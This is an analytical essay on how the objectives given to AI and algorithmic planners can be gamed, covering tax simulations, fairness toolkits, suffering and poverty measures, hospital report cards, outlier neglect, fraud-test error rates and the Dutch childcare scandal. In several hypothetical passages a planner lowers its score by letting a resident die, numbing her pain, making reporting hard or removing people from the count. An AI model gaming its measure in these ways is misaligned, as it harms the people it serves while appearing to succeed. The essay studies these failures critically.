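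Compared with a free market, the AI planner's taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so the product of the two was about 31% higher. The product was also 16% higher than under the next-best tax schedule, which came from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. That comparison somewhat favours the AI planner, because the formula assumes a single tax period and doesn't aim to maximise this product. The less skilled workers ended up with more coins under the AI planner than under any of the alternatives, so the gain in equality didn't come only from making the more skilled workers poorer.

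Zheng and colleagues also tried sharing all income equally. Incomes became perfectly equal, but output fell so low that the product of equality and output was far lower than under the other tax schedules. A planner whose only objective was equality would have had no reason to choose a different schedule.

The objective counts coins but still leaves out labour, which the workers' own utility includes. A schedule that got everyone to work to exhaustion for slightly more money would therefore score well. In a 2021 version of the work, Zheng and colleagues also trained the planner on the workers' utility, weighted toward those with low incomes. This planner beat the Saez schedule by 8% on that measure and by 12% on equality times productivity. In a much simpler economy with no trade and only one tax period, it arrived at nearly the same taxes as the formula. This is good evidence that the training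 method works, and that the planner's advantage in the larger simulation comes from things the formula doesn't cover.

The workers also learned to game the taxes by alternating between high and low incomes instead of earning about the same in each period. Suppose the tax rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 coins in tax. If she earns 200 in one period and nothing in the other, she pays 70. Zheng and colleagues saw this behaviour under both the Saez schedule and their own, because both had lower rates on some high incomes than on lower ones. Their planner still did well, since it had learned its taxes from workers who were free to behave this way.

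The AI-designed tax schedule had less of an advantage with real people. Zheng and colleagues paid online workers to play a simplified version of the game, without trading, under a fixed schedule taken from the AI simulations. The schedule did about as well as the Saez schedule on equality times productivity, and better than every alternative on a measure of utility that gave more weight to the poor. Many players blocked others from reaching wood and stone, which the simulated workers hadn't learned to do. The researchers don't endorse the schedule for any real economy.

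Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, gave a planner a way to infer workers' hidden traits, such as skill, from their behaviour. In the same simulation, it achieved considerably more equality than a standard reinforcement learning method at about the same productivity. Another method they tested pursued equality, but output fell markedly and it did worse overall, even though output counted towards the score it was supposed to maximise. An objective that penalises lost output therefore doesn't guarantee that a planner will preserve output, because the planner may not find the highest-scoring policy.

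### Fairness constraints that make a system worse

Levelling down has happened in machine learning software that people use. Developers often require a system to treat groups equally by some measure and otherwise be as accurate as possible. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The measure here is *recall*, the share of true cases the system finds.

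Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white patients will develop cancer. The numbers are invented, but the steps follow their example.

| | Black patients found | White patients found | Gap | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| It flags more Black patients | 70 | 80 | 10 | 50 |
| It also flags fewer white patients | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |

The first change finds ten more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Going further would produce too many false alarms, so the developers close the rest of the gap by making the system detect fewer cancers in white patients. Ten white patients lose their early diagnosis without any Black patient gaining one. The final system fully meets the fairness requirement but misses as many cancers as the original.

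A developer can reach this result without ever deciding to harm white patients. The software searches for the most accurate system with no gap. Changing the predictions with the lowest confidence reduces accuracy least, and both groups have some of these. Raising recall for Black patients all the way to 80 would mean changing predictions with higher confidence, which reduces accuracy more than raising their recall by less and lowering recall for white patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that, for systems with reliable confidence scores, moving both groups towards each other is the best way to satisfy such a requirement.

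They then ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the group that had been doing worse improved and the group doing better declined. The usual reports would not show this, because they give only the gap between the groups, not each group's own result. The researchers also describe a study of image recognition by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap while lowering average recall for every group.

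Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which require recall of at least, for example, 70% in each group instead of equal recall. The second row of the table satisfies this, and lowering recall for white patients would not help to meet it. They tested the approach on a standard set of census records in which an ordinary system gave women far fewer positive decisions than men. Requiring parity raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. A minimum rate raised the women's rate as much as parity did, left the men's unchanged, and made the system more accurate than it was under parity. A higher minimum raised the women's rate to match the men's, but reduced accuracy further.

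These results come from the data the systems had been trained on, so they show that levelling up is possible but not how well it would work on new cases. Levelling up also requires spare capacity. If a clinic can scan only 500 people, or an employer has ten jobs, extra places for one group have to come from another. This isn't levelling down, because one group gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that a model usually has no information about how much capacity is available, and they want institutions to pay for the additional scans.

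Not all fairness researchers object to strictly equalising errors. A 2021 paper by Kuppler and colleagues, which Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise, argued that there is no obvious reason why some people should face a higher chance of error than others. That is a good argument for closing the gap, but it doesn't favour closing it at 70 over closing it at 80. To prefer 70 and 70 to 70 and 80, someone would have to believe that equality is worth ten missed cancers, and one can accept Temkin's view that equality has some value without believing that. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists levelling down among the criticisms of group fairness measures and reports cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off.

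Mittelstadt and colleagues allow one use of levelling down that resembles Benton County's. A developer could deliberately make a system worse for the group that brings in the most money, so that the company can't profitably release it until it works for everyone. The company bears the loss only as long as the system stays unreleased. If the company released it anyway, patients would be harmed by missed diagnoses.

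## Reducing suffering, and measures that improve when people are removed

People who disagree about what makes a life good can often agree that suffering is bad. A council that can't settle on a definition of welfare might therefore ask its planner only to reduce suffering. The moral theory behind such a request is *negative utilitarianism*. *The World Destruction Argument* (Knutsson, 2019) defines it as the view that an act is right if and only if no other available act would lead to less total suffering. Happiness has no weight under this definition, though weaker versions of the theory count it and give suffering more weight.

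The philosopher Karl Popper suggested aiming for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. In reply, R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagined a ruler with a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying of other causes, and using the weapon would prevent all of that suffering. Negative utilitarianism therefore makes it the ruler's duty to use it, which Smart thinks would plainly be wicked.

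The argument holds even if most lives are good. If nine of the town's ten residents never felt pain again and the tenth had one headache, an empty town would still contain less suffering.

Smart applied the same reasoning to killing one person. On negative utilitarian grounds, a painless killing benefits the victim, and even a stabbing can, because the pain is brief compared with the toothache and illness that most people have ahead of them. Losing a breadwinner and living in fear of murder would also cause suffering, but Smart notes that a state could manage both by issuing licences to kill. A planner could act on this reasoning without a superweapon. If it dispatches ambulances, it can reduce an unconscious resident's future suffering to zero by not sending one and letting her die.

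### Replies to the objection

One reply is to retreat to a weaker version. Suppose the town's future holds 80 points of happiness and 20 of suffering, and each point of suffering counts $k$ times as much as a point of happiness. The future is then worth

$$80 - 20k$$

The town is worth keeping with $k=3$ but not with $k=5$. The weaker version therefore justifies destruction in fewer cases, but how many depends on a weight that somebody has to choose. Some philosophers close to the theory have not accepted its strong form. J. W. N. Watkins called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian", according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, but he rejected the version that Smart attacked.

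Another reply adds a rule against killing. Popper had two principles besides the duty to minimise suffering, which R. N. Smart summarises as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, thought it uncharitable to read Popper as holding the strong theory (*Negative utilitarianism*, 1989). R. N. Smart replied that we oppose tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and there would be no later misery once the weapon had killed everyone. If the principles instead hold regardless of their effect on suffering, they conflict with the duty to minimise it, and he thought that anyone who took that duty seriously would override them.

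That last step seems too quick, because somebody can take suffering very seriously and still rank a rule against killing above it. The website Socrethics describes philosophers who do this by treating human rights as a side constraint, a limit on what anyone may do to reduce suffering. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) instead changes the goal to include people's need for autonomy as well as their need not to suffer. When meeting one person's needs would frustrate another's, the theory gives no automatic verdict and calls for a fuller ethical analysis. Either approach would stop Smart's ruler, but a rule that forbids only killing wouldn't necessarily make the planner send the ambulance.

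Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, under which the right act is the one that maximises happiness minus suffering, has the same problem. Suppose someone can kill the ten residents, whose welfare totals 60, and replace them with ten new people at 6.1 each. The total rises to 61, so the killing is right under this theory. The same would be true in a paradise without any suffering, as long as the replacements were slightly happier. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described this *replacement argument* in 1984, and Knutsson finds that hardly anyone has mentioned it since, while people keep raising the objection to negative utilitarianism.

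Knutsson then compares the defences open to each side. Both traditional and negative utilitarians can say that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. A negative utilitarian can argue, for instance, that if all humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them. Saying that good people should train themselves never to consider mass murder helps neither side, because the act would still be right under either theory. Knutsson also considers artificial general intelligence (AI with at least human-level ability across a wide range of tasks), which might kill everyone and then create vastly more sentient beings as it spread through space. A negative utilitarian therefore has a reason not to unleash it, whereas a traditional utilitarian might welcome the new beings if they were happy.

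This argument works as a comparison between two theories, but it doesn't defend negative utilitarianism against someone who rejects both because killing wrongs the person killed. The symmetry between them also depends on an agent that can create people as well as kill them. A planner that runs home care can't create happier replacements, but it can easily neglect someone. The death of a resident whose life is worth living makes the planner's score worse if its target is happiness minus suffering, but better if its target is suffering alone.

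### Less pain on the form

Smart's ruler would have the same duty even if he could measure suffering perfectly, so the fault there is in the goal. Many other ways of lowering a suffering score work only because the measurement is poor. Suppose the resident at 1 has a broken hip and reports her pain on a form each month.

| What the planner does | Reported pain | Actual pain |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the hip | Falls | Falls |
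| Makes the form long and hard to find | Falls | Stays the same |
| Gives her a drug that leaves her too drowsy to answer | Falls | May stay the same |
| Numbs the pain and leaves the hip broken | Falls | Falls |
| Lets her die in her sleep | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |

A perfect pain meter would remove the planner's reason to discourage her from reporting pain or to make her too drowsy to answer, but the planner would still have a reason to numb her or let her die. If the council wanted her to walk again, pain was a bad proxy for what it wanted, however accurate the meter. But if the council cared only about pain, numbing her or letting her die achieves its goal, and anyone who objects is objecting to that goal.

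### Removal from the count

The Chinese officials who bribed police to keep petitioners out of the statistics used *removal from the count*. People also stop being measured if they die, or if a planner moves them to another town or reclassifies them, for example by counting people in long-term care as patients instead of residents. Any measure that covers only the people currently on record can be manipulated this way, whatever it was meant to capture.

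Removing the residents at 1 and 3 leaves eight people with welfare levels of 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, for a total of 56. The differences between these levels, counting each pair twice, add up to 88, so the Gini coefficient is $88/(2 \times 8 \times 56) = 0.10$. The last column still counts the two removed residents, each with a welfare of 0.

| Measure | Today | Residents at 1 and 3 removed | Removed but counted as 0 |
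|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Total shortfall below 5 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Average × (1 − Gini) | 4.74 | 6.31 | 4.04 |
| Welfare of the worst-off | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | 60 | 56 | 56 |

Every measure except the sum improves when the two residents are removed, although nobody has gained anything. The average times one minus the Gini coefficient rises by a third, even though levelling down could never raise it. The worst-off rule would protect the resident at 1 better than any other rule while she is on the list, but its score improves the most when she is removed.

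If the measure is the average, removals continue past the very poor, because removing anyone below the average raises it and puts more people below it. If the planner removes everyone below 6.0, the average becomes 7.3. The residents at 6 and 7 are now below average, and removing them leaves 8, 8 and 9, with an average of 8.3. One more round leaves only the resident at 9. The economist Tyler Cowen observed in 1989 that a theory that maximises average utility can't avoid recommending the death of everyone below the mean.

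Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, quote Cowen and point out that official poverty statistics have the same defect, since the share of people in poverty falls when a poor person dies. They say the usual measures that account for the depth of poverty also fall, but Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016), in *FGT Old-Age Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox*, show that these can rise. Suppose nine people live far below the poverty line and a tenth lives just below it. If the tenth dies, the average shortfall rises because hers was the smallest. A planner that minimised such a measure would gain most if the very poorest disappeared.

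### Keeping the dead on the list

Removing people lowers the sum because a missing person contributes nothing to it. The sum of square roots, which gives priority to the worse-off, falls for the same reason, from 23.8 to 21.1. The plain sum protects people only weakly, because removing the resident at 1 would still raise it if her neighbours gained two points.

Averages and poverty measures need a fixed list of everyone present at the start, including those who later die or leave. In the last column of the table, both missing residents are still counted, and every measure gets worse. The fixed list removes the gain that came only from changing who was counted, but it doesn't stop the planner from sacrificing someone to benefit the others.

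Keeping the dead in the count doesn't answer Smart's argument either. The dead don't suffer, so they add zero to the total, and total suffering still falls when someone who was suffering dies. A sum of welfare has a similar problem if someone's life goes so badly that the planner scores it at −2. Recording her death as 0 raises the total by two points.

Whoever designs a poverty measure therefore has to decide how to count people who have died. Kanbur and Mukherjee assign each person who dies early a fictitious income for the years she should still have had. Her death leaves measured poverty unchanged if that income equals what she earned while alive, and increases it if the income is lower. They assume that nobody, however poor, is better off dead. According to Lefèbvre and colleagues, the first choice reflects the view that a poverty measure shouldn't respond to mortality at all, and the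 second reflects the view that dying early is itself a serious deprivation that the measure should include.

Kanbur and Mukherjee also propose a simple version. Choose a normal lifespan $L$, say 80 years, and count everyone who would be alive today if they had reached it. If people at income level $Y_i$ live for $l_i$ years and a new person takes the place of each one who dies, then for every living person at that level there are $I(L/l_i)$ people to count, where $I$ rounds up to a whole number. Measured poverty becomes

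$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{poor}} I\!\left(\frac{L}{l_i}\right)\left(\frac{z-Y_i}{z}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $z$ is the poverty line, $N$ is the number of people counted, and a higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to the very poor. With $\alpha=0$ the formula just counts heads. Imagine 100 living people, of whom 20 are poor and live to 40 while the rest live to 80. The usual poverty rate is 20%. But each poor person alive today has a dead counterpart who should also be here, which makes 40 poor out of 120, or 33%.

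*Too Young to Die* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2021) shows why adding a separate term for early deaths, without changing how the poverty rate is calculated, can go wrong. In its example, two people are born each year and nobody lives more than two years. In society A both one-year-olds are poor, in B one is poor and one is dead, and in C both are dead.

| | Share of the living who are poor | Share of those born in the last two years who are dead | Average of the two |
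|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Society B | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Society C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The moves from A to B and from B to C each replace one poor person with a dead one. The index gets worse after the first move but better after the second, so a planner that started at B could improve its score by letting the last poor person die. This happens because one column is divided by the number of living people and the other by the number of everyone, living or dead.

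Baland and colleagues divide by everybody in both. With $f$ people alive and not poor, $p$ alive and poor, and $d$ dead before a set age, one of their two indices is

$$\frac{p + \gamma d}{f + p + d}$$

where $\gamma$ is how much worse it is to lose a year of life than to spend it in poverty. They argue that $\gamma$ should be at least 1. With $\gamma = 2$, societies A, B and C score 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, so each death now counts as a loss.

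Counting years of life lost to early death makes a large difference to real poverty statistics. In Botswana, extreme poverty fell from 33.6% to 29.5% between 1990 and 2000, while life expectancy fell from 63.6 years to 45.6. Across the developing world in 2015, 705 million people were in extreme poverty, and 402 million years of life were lost to early deaths that year. Ignoring those years understates total deprivation by at least 36%. In 8% of the country-periods that Baland and colleagues examined, poverty and total deprivation moved in opposite directions.

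The index still has a gap that a planner could exploit. It stops counting dead people once they would have passed a set age. *Integrating mortality into poverty measurement through the Poverty-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2025) sets that age at 50 for the 402 million figure. If a poor 60-year-old dies, she disappears from the top and the bottom of the fraction, and the index improves just as the ordinary poverty rate would. This simplification is reasonable for comparing countries, but many of the people who depend on a home-care planner are older than 50.

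### Births and migration

A fixed list of people leaves out children born after it was made, and the planner has no more reason to look after them than any other resident the objective omits. The list therefore has to include newcomers, but the planner can then improve its score by influencing who joins the population.

If the planner maximises the average, it will discourage the birth of a child who would have a decent life at 5. If it maximises the sum, it will favour any birth that adds to the total, and will rank a town of 61 people at 1 above the present town of ten. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the *repugnant conclusion*. Counting newcomers in the sum also brings back the problem of replacement. If the resident at 1 dies and a child is born who will live at 6, the total rises by five points, even though the dead woman is still counted at 0. I know of no welfare function that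 avoids all of these problems, but a town can avoid most of them by giving its planner no say over births.

It is harder to stop a planner from influencing migration, because poor services alone can make people leave. Kanbur and Mukherjee tentatively suggest treating an emigrant as if she had exactly the poverty-line income in the years she is away. That may suit a statistician who doesn't want migration to change poverty figures, but a planner could exploit it. If the poverty line is 5 and the planner sends the two poor residents, with incomes of 1 and 3, to another town, each now counts as having 5. The total shortfall drops from 6 to 0, the same result as leaving them out of the count.

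Counting emigrants as 0 would remove that incentive but create the opposite one. The planner would lose six points when a resident at 6 left for a better job, so it might try to stop her. It could instead count emigrants at the last level it recorded before they left. It would then gain nothing from driving people out, but it would also have no incentive to consider what happened to them afterwards. The only accurate option is to find out how they are doing, which takes money and cooperation from the places they moved to.

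Average welfare can also fall when someone arrives, even if nobody is worse off. If a refugee's welfare rises from 0 to 4 when she moves to town, and the welfare of the original ten residents stays the same, the average falls from 6.0 to 5.8. Reporting her welfare separately from theirs would show that she gained and they lost nothing.

### Surgeons' report cards

Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on how people respond to a measure that counts only the cases they accept. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These "report cards" adjusted for how ill the patients were, but only using information in their records. Two patients whose records listed diabetes might get the same adjustment even if the surgeon could see that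 one was far sicker.

In an invented example, a surgeon with 100 patients gains by refusing the sickest. Of these patients, 80 each have a 1% risk of dying after surgery. The other 20 each have a 10% risk of dying with surgery and 20% without it.

| | Operates on all 100 | Refuses the 20 sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths after surgery | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Published death rate | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths among those refused | 0 | 4 |
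| Expected deaths in total | 2.8 | 4.8 |

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this in the 1987 to 1994 records of Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers older Americans. They measured how ill patients were before treatment by how much hospital care they had used in the previous year, and compared the trend in New York and Pennsylvania with the trend in other states. After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill than the trend elsewhere would predict, depending on the measure and the assumed starting date. Heart attack patients in general showed no such fall. Hospitals have little chance to select these patients because a heart attack is an emergency, so the fall among bypass patients came from a change in who was chosen for surgery.

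In a 1996 survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Hospitals also operated on more people. A heart attack patient's chance of having bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 13%, and the whole increase was among patients who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Extra low-risk operations lower a surgeon's death rate, just as refusing high-risk ones does. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards led to higher spending and worse health, particularly for sicker patients.

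However, more of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped for them. Several earlier studies had found dramatic improvements in New York's bypass results, but nearly all the evidence came from patients who had the operation, and the make-up of that group had changed. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by following everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Their study covers two states and only the first few years, and it uses past hospital use to judge how ill patients were, which is a rough guide. The shift towards healthier patients is well supported, but the overall effect of the report cards is less certain.

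### Readmission penalties

The evidence is more mixed for a later American policy. From October 2012, Medicare cut payments to hospitals where too many patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia were readmitted within 30 days of going home. The policy aimed to improve care after discharge. But a patient who dies at home can't be readmitted, and a patient the hospital keeps under observation without formally admitting doesn't count as a readmission.

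Wadhera and colleagues reported in 2018 that after the policy began, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks. Khera and colleagues found that same year that deaths after discharge among heart failure patients had been rising before the policy, and that the trend didn't change noticeably when it began. When Wadhera and colleagues counted all deaths within 45 days of admission rather than discharge, including those in hospital, they found no significant link with the policy. If hospitals had started sending more dying patients home, deaths after discharge would rise without any more people dying. It therefore remains unproven that the penalties raised mortality.

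## How systems class people as outliers, errors or not worth helping

The heart surgeons who refused their sickest patients knew whom they were refusing, but a planner can write someone off before anybody has looked at her case. A model that minimises its average error may learn very little about people who are unlike the rest. An office that tolerates a certain rate of mistakes usually doesn't know which people those mistakes affect. If a planner spends its money where it will change the measure most, it passes over people whose improvement wouldn't show up in that measure.

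### Average error and rare cases

An *outlier* is a person whose data lie far from the pattern a model has fitted to everyone else's. Most models learn by minimising their average error over all the training cases, so a rare kind of case has little influence on what they learn.

Suppose a council uses speech recognition on its benefits phone line. For 99% of callers it gets 2% of requests wrong. The other 1% have an accent it rarely heard in training, and it gets half of their requests wrong. The overall error rate is

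$$0.99 \times 2\% + 0.01 \times 50\% = 2.48\%$$

The council can truthfully announce that the system gets more than 97% of requests right. If the developers have time for only one improvement, halving the error rate for the common accents would raise this figure by almost a percentage point, while halving it for the rare accent would raise it by only a quarter of a point. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this combination of good overall accuracy and poor accuracy for a minority *representation disparity*.

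Testing often fails to catch this problem. Mundt, Ovalle and colleagues point out in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) that developers usually evaluate a model with the same kind of average they used to train it, which gives every data point equal weight. The test therefore gives the rare callers as little weight as the training did.

Data cleaning can remove such people from the count altogether. Analysts often delete extreme values before they train a model, because they may be typing errors. A simple rule is to delete everything more than two standard deviations from the average. In the ten-person town, the average welfare is 6.0 and the standard deviation is about 2.3, so the rule deletes any score below about 1.4. That removes the resident at 1, whose score the analyst may have mistaken for a typing error, and raises the average to 6.6.

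Deleting bad data makes sense, especially when someone may have planted it. But Hashimoto and colleagues note that a group of false records from an attacker can look just like a badly served minority, because the model has high errors on both. In a town of ten, someone could check whether a record is real by phoning the resident. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can resist the attacker and still be fair to minorities it doesn't know about.

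### When badly served people leave

The problem can also grow over time. If people stop using a system that serves them badly, they stop supplying data, and the next version serves the remaining members of their group even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the number of users $\lambda_k$ in group $k$ by

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average error, $\nu$ is the share of users who stay at that level of error, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers each round.

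One of their examples can be restated in terms of the temperature of a community room. Half the town likes the room at 18 degrees and the other half at 22. Each week the planner sets the temperature to the average preference of last week's visitors, and equal numbers of new people from both halves try the room. At 20 degrees both groups are equally uncomfortable, and under the example's retention rule, 37% of each group come back.

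This balance doesn't last. If a few more of the people who like 18 degrees come one week, the room gets slightly cooler. More of them then return and fewer of the others do, which makes it cooler still. While the gap between the groups is small, it grows by about 10% a week. Once the room is close to 18 degrees, about 98% of the people who like 22 don't come back after a visit. The planner then satisfies its regular visitors almost perfectly, and its data include hardly anyone who likes 22.

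Hashimoto and colleagues got a similar result in a simulated classification task. Two groups began with the same number of users and similarly high accuracy. Each round, each group gained 1,000 users and lost a share equal to the model's error rate for that group. In most runs, chance differences led one group's accuracy to fall sharply after about 300 rounds. A group's size levels off where departures match arrivals, so a group with a 2% error rate would settle at 1,000/0.02 = 50,000 users, and one with a 50% error rate at 2,000, or about 4% of the total.

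The researchers also collected 1,000 responses from paid online workers who used an autocomplete keyboard to retype tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English. Among those typing African-American English, about 70% said they would keep using the keyboard after ordinary training, compared with about 85% after training that gave more weight to high-error cases. The evidence that the minority would shrink is weaker, because the researchers simulated the decline from these answers instead of observing users leave. They also assigned the tweets, so participants may have been typing in a dialect that wasn't their own.

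How far the result applies to public services depends on what people do when a service fails them. A claimant can't change governments the way a customer can change keyboards, but she can stop applying. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models loan and job applicants as staying in the system if it approves them, and someone who has been turned down for home care twice may similarly leave. In other services the feedback runs the opposite way. A resident whose home care fails may end up in hospital, where she generates far more data than her healthy neighbours.

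In each of these cases, developers chose to minimise the average error, and buyers accepted a low average as proof that the system worked. Nobody decided to serve a particular person badly. The caller with the rare accent knows only that the machine didn't understand her, and may think she mumbled. Separate error rates for each group would reveal the problem, as would checking the deleted records and calling a few people who had stopped using the line. Measuring error rates by group is often hard, because many services don't know which group their users belong to.

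### A test that clears 95% of honest people

A system can also handle everyone's data carefully and still harm many people, because somebody has decided that its error rate is acceptable. Suppose a million people claim a benefit and 1% of them commit fraud. A test that catches 90% of the fraud and clears 95% of the honest claimants would still wrongly flag 49,500 honest people.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
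|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| **Total** | **58,500** | **941,500** | **1,000,000** |

The test flags 9,000 guilty people and 49,500 innocent ones, so only about 15% of those flagged have done anything wrong. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of the honest claimants produces more flags than catching 90% of the fraudulent ones. For even half of the flags to be correct, the test would have to clear 99.1% of honest claimants.

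Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The test is right about 95% of the time, but clearing everyone without testing them would be right 99% of the time.

The harm the test does depends on what a flag leads to, which the table doesn't show. If it leads to a short phone call, 49,500 honest people lose ten minutes each, which most of them would probably forgive. If it stops their payments, many of them can't pay the rent. An office that knows this and goes ahead anyway is treating these people as an *acceptable loss*, a harm that a decision-maker has foreseen and considers justified. Whether such a harm can be justified is a moral question. Many offices never ask it, because they pick the threshold that gives their inspectors a manageable number of cases.

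It also matters whether the 49,500 are the same people each year. If the errors are random and the test runs every year, about 40% of honest claimants will be flagged at least once in ten years. If the test reacts to something lasting, such as an irregular income, it may flag the same people every time. The annual error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second a small group bears nearly all of the harm.

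An honest claimant who is flagged knows the test was wrong about her, but not that it was wrong about most of the other people it flagged. The office could find this out by thoroughly investigating a random sample of flagged cases before it punished anyone. It would also need to investigate a sample of cleared cases to see what fraud it was missing.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents could claim a childcare benefit but had to pay part of the cost themselves. According to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), from 2012 onwards the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their share. It stopped their benefit without giving reasons and regarded dual nationality as suspicious.

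Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of parents were accused. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that many of them were financially ruined and hundreds of children were removed from their homes.

The scandal was only partly about an algorithm, though people often describe it that way. The tax authority used a risk model to score applications, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. The model helped choose whom officials investigated and made foreign parents more likely to be chosen, but it played no part in deciding what happened to them next.

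That came from the law, or at least from how the tax authority and the courts read it. A parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share lost the whole benefit for the year. To use invented figures, a parent who received €10,000, had to pay €1,000 herself and could document only €900 would have had to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

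Officials also made things worse in ways that did not depend on the model or that rule. When they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped the benefit for all the parents who used it. They also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents they had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence.

The all-or-nothing rule seems to account for most of the severity of the harm, while the risk model affected who was exposed to it. If the tax authority had kept the model but reclaimed only the missing €100, a wrongly suspected parent would have faced discrimination, some paperwork and a small bill. Without the model, a random check could still have ruined the same parent under the all-or-nothing rule.

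The official inquiries did not blame software either. A committee of the Dutch House of Representatives heard witnesses under oath for its report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). It concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part, and that parents had been powerless to fight back, according to Dutch News' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned a few weeks later.

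*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), the Dutch House of Representatives' report from a second inquiry, looked at the state's fight against fraud more broadly. According to NL Times, it found, among other things, that stricter legislation led agencies to treat innocent mistakes more harshly, while digitisation and budget cuts left people with less help completing their forms. It also found that politicians and the press had stirred up alarm about fraud, and the committee warned that the same thing could happen again.

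A parent in this position had almost no way to find out what had gone wrong. She got no reasons, and some parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017, but the court didn't change its reading of the law until two years later. Statistics on the share of accused parents who turned out to have cheated, broken down by nationality, would have exposed the pattern earlier. But the Ombudsman's experience suggests that information alone wouldn't have been enough.

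### Pupils on the bubble

A system can deny a person help even if no one suspects her of anything, because helping her would do little to improve the measure it optimizes. Suppose a school is judged by how many pupils pass a test and has ten hours of tutoring to give to one of three pupils.

| Pupil | Chance of passing without tutoring | Chance with tutoring | Marks gained from tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
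| Well above the pass mark | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| Just below it | 45% | 70% | 5 |
| Far below it | 2% | 5% | 12 |

In these invented figures, the pupil far below the pass mark would learn the most. But a planner that maximised passes would give all ten hours to the pupil just below the mark. Similarly, a planner that tries to reduce the number of people below a welfare threshold favours those nearest to it.

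*Below the bubble* (Booher-Jennings, 2005) describes teachers sorting pupils without a computer at an urban elementary school in Texas, where the state rated schools by test results. Teachers directed resources to "bubble kids", who were close to passing, and to "accountable" pupils, whose results affected the school's rating. They also tried to protect the rating by referring other pupils for special education. Booher-Jennings called this *educational triage*, after the sorting of casualties into those who will recover anyway, those whom treatment can save and those it can't.

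According to the newspaper column *TAKS push not so equal* (TAKS was the Texas test), bubble kids got sessions with the reading specialist, Saturday tutoring and small-group teaching, and even the librarians and the PE teacher read with them. Lower-scoring pupils mostly did not get this help.

Another column, *Is TAKS approach fair?*, describes a planning meeting where a teacher asked whether she needed to worry about a child who wasn't accountable, and a colleague told her not to. The only reason some pupils didn't count was that they had joined the school after an October deadline. One Dallas elementary school left out 20% of its pupils for this reason in 2005.

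Booher-Jennings (2006), in *No Child's mandates failing some students*, accepts that doctors in an overcrowded emergency room have to use triage, rationing care to do the most good for the most people. Triage in schools is a problem because it sorts students to maximize passes rather than learning.

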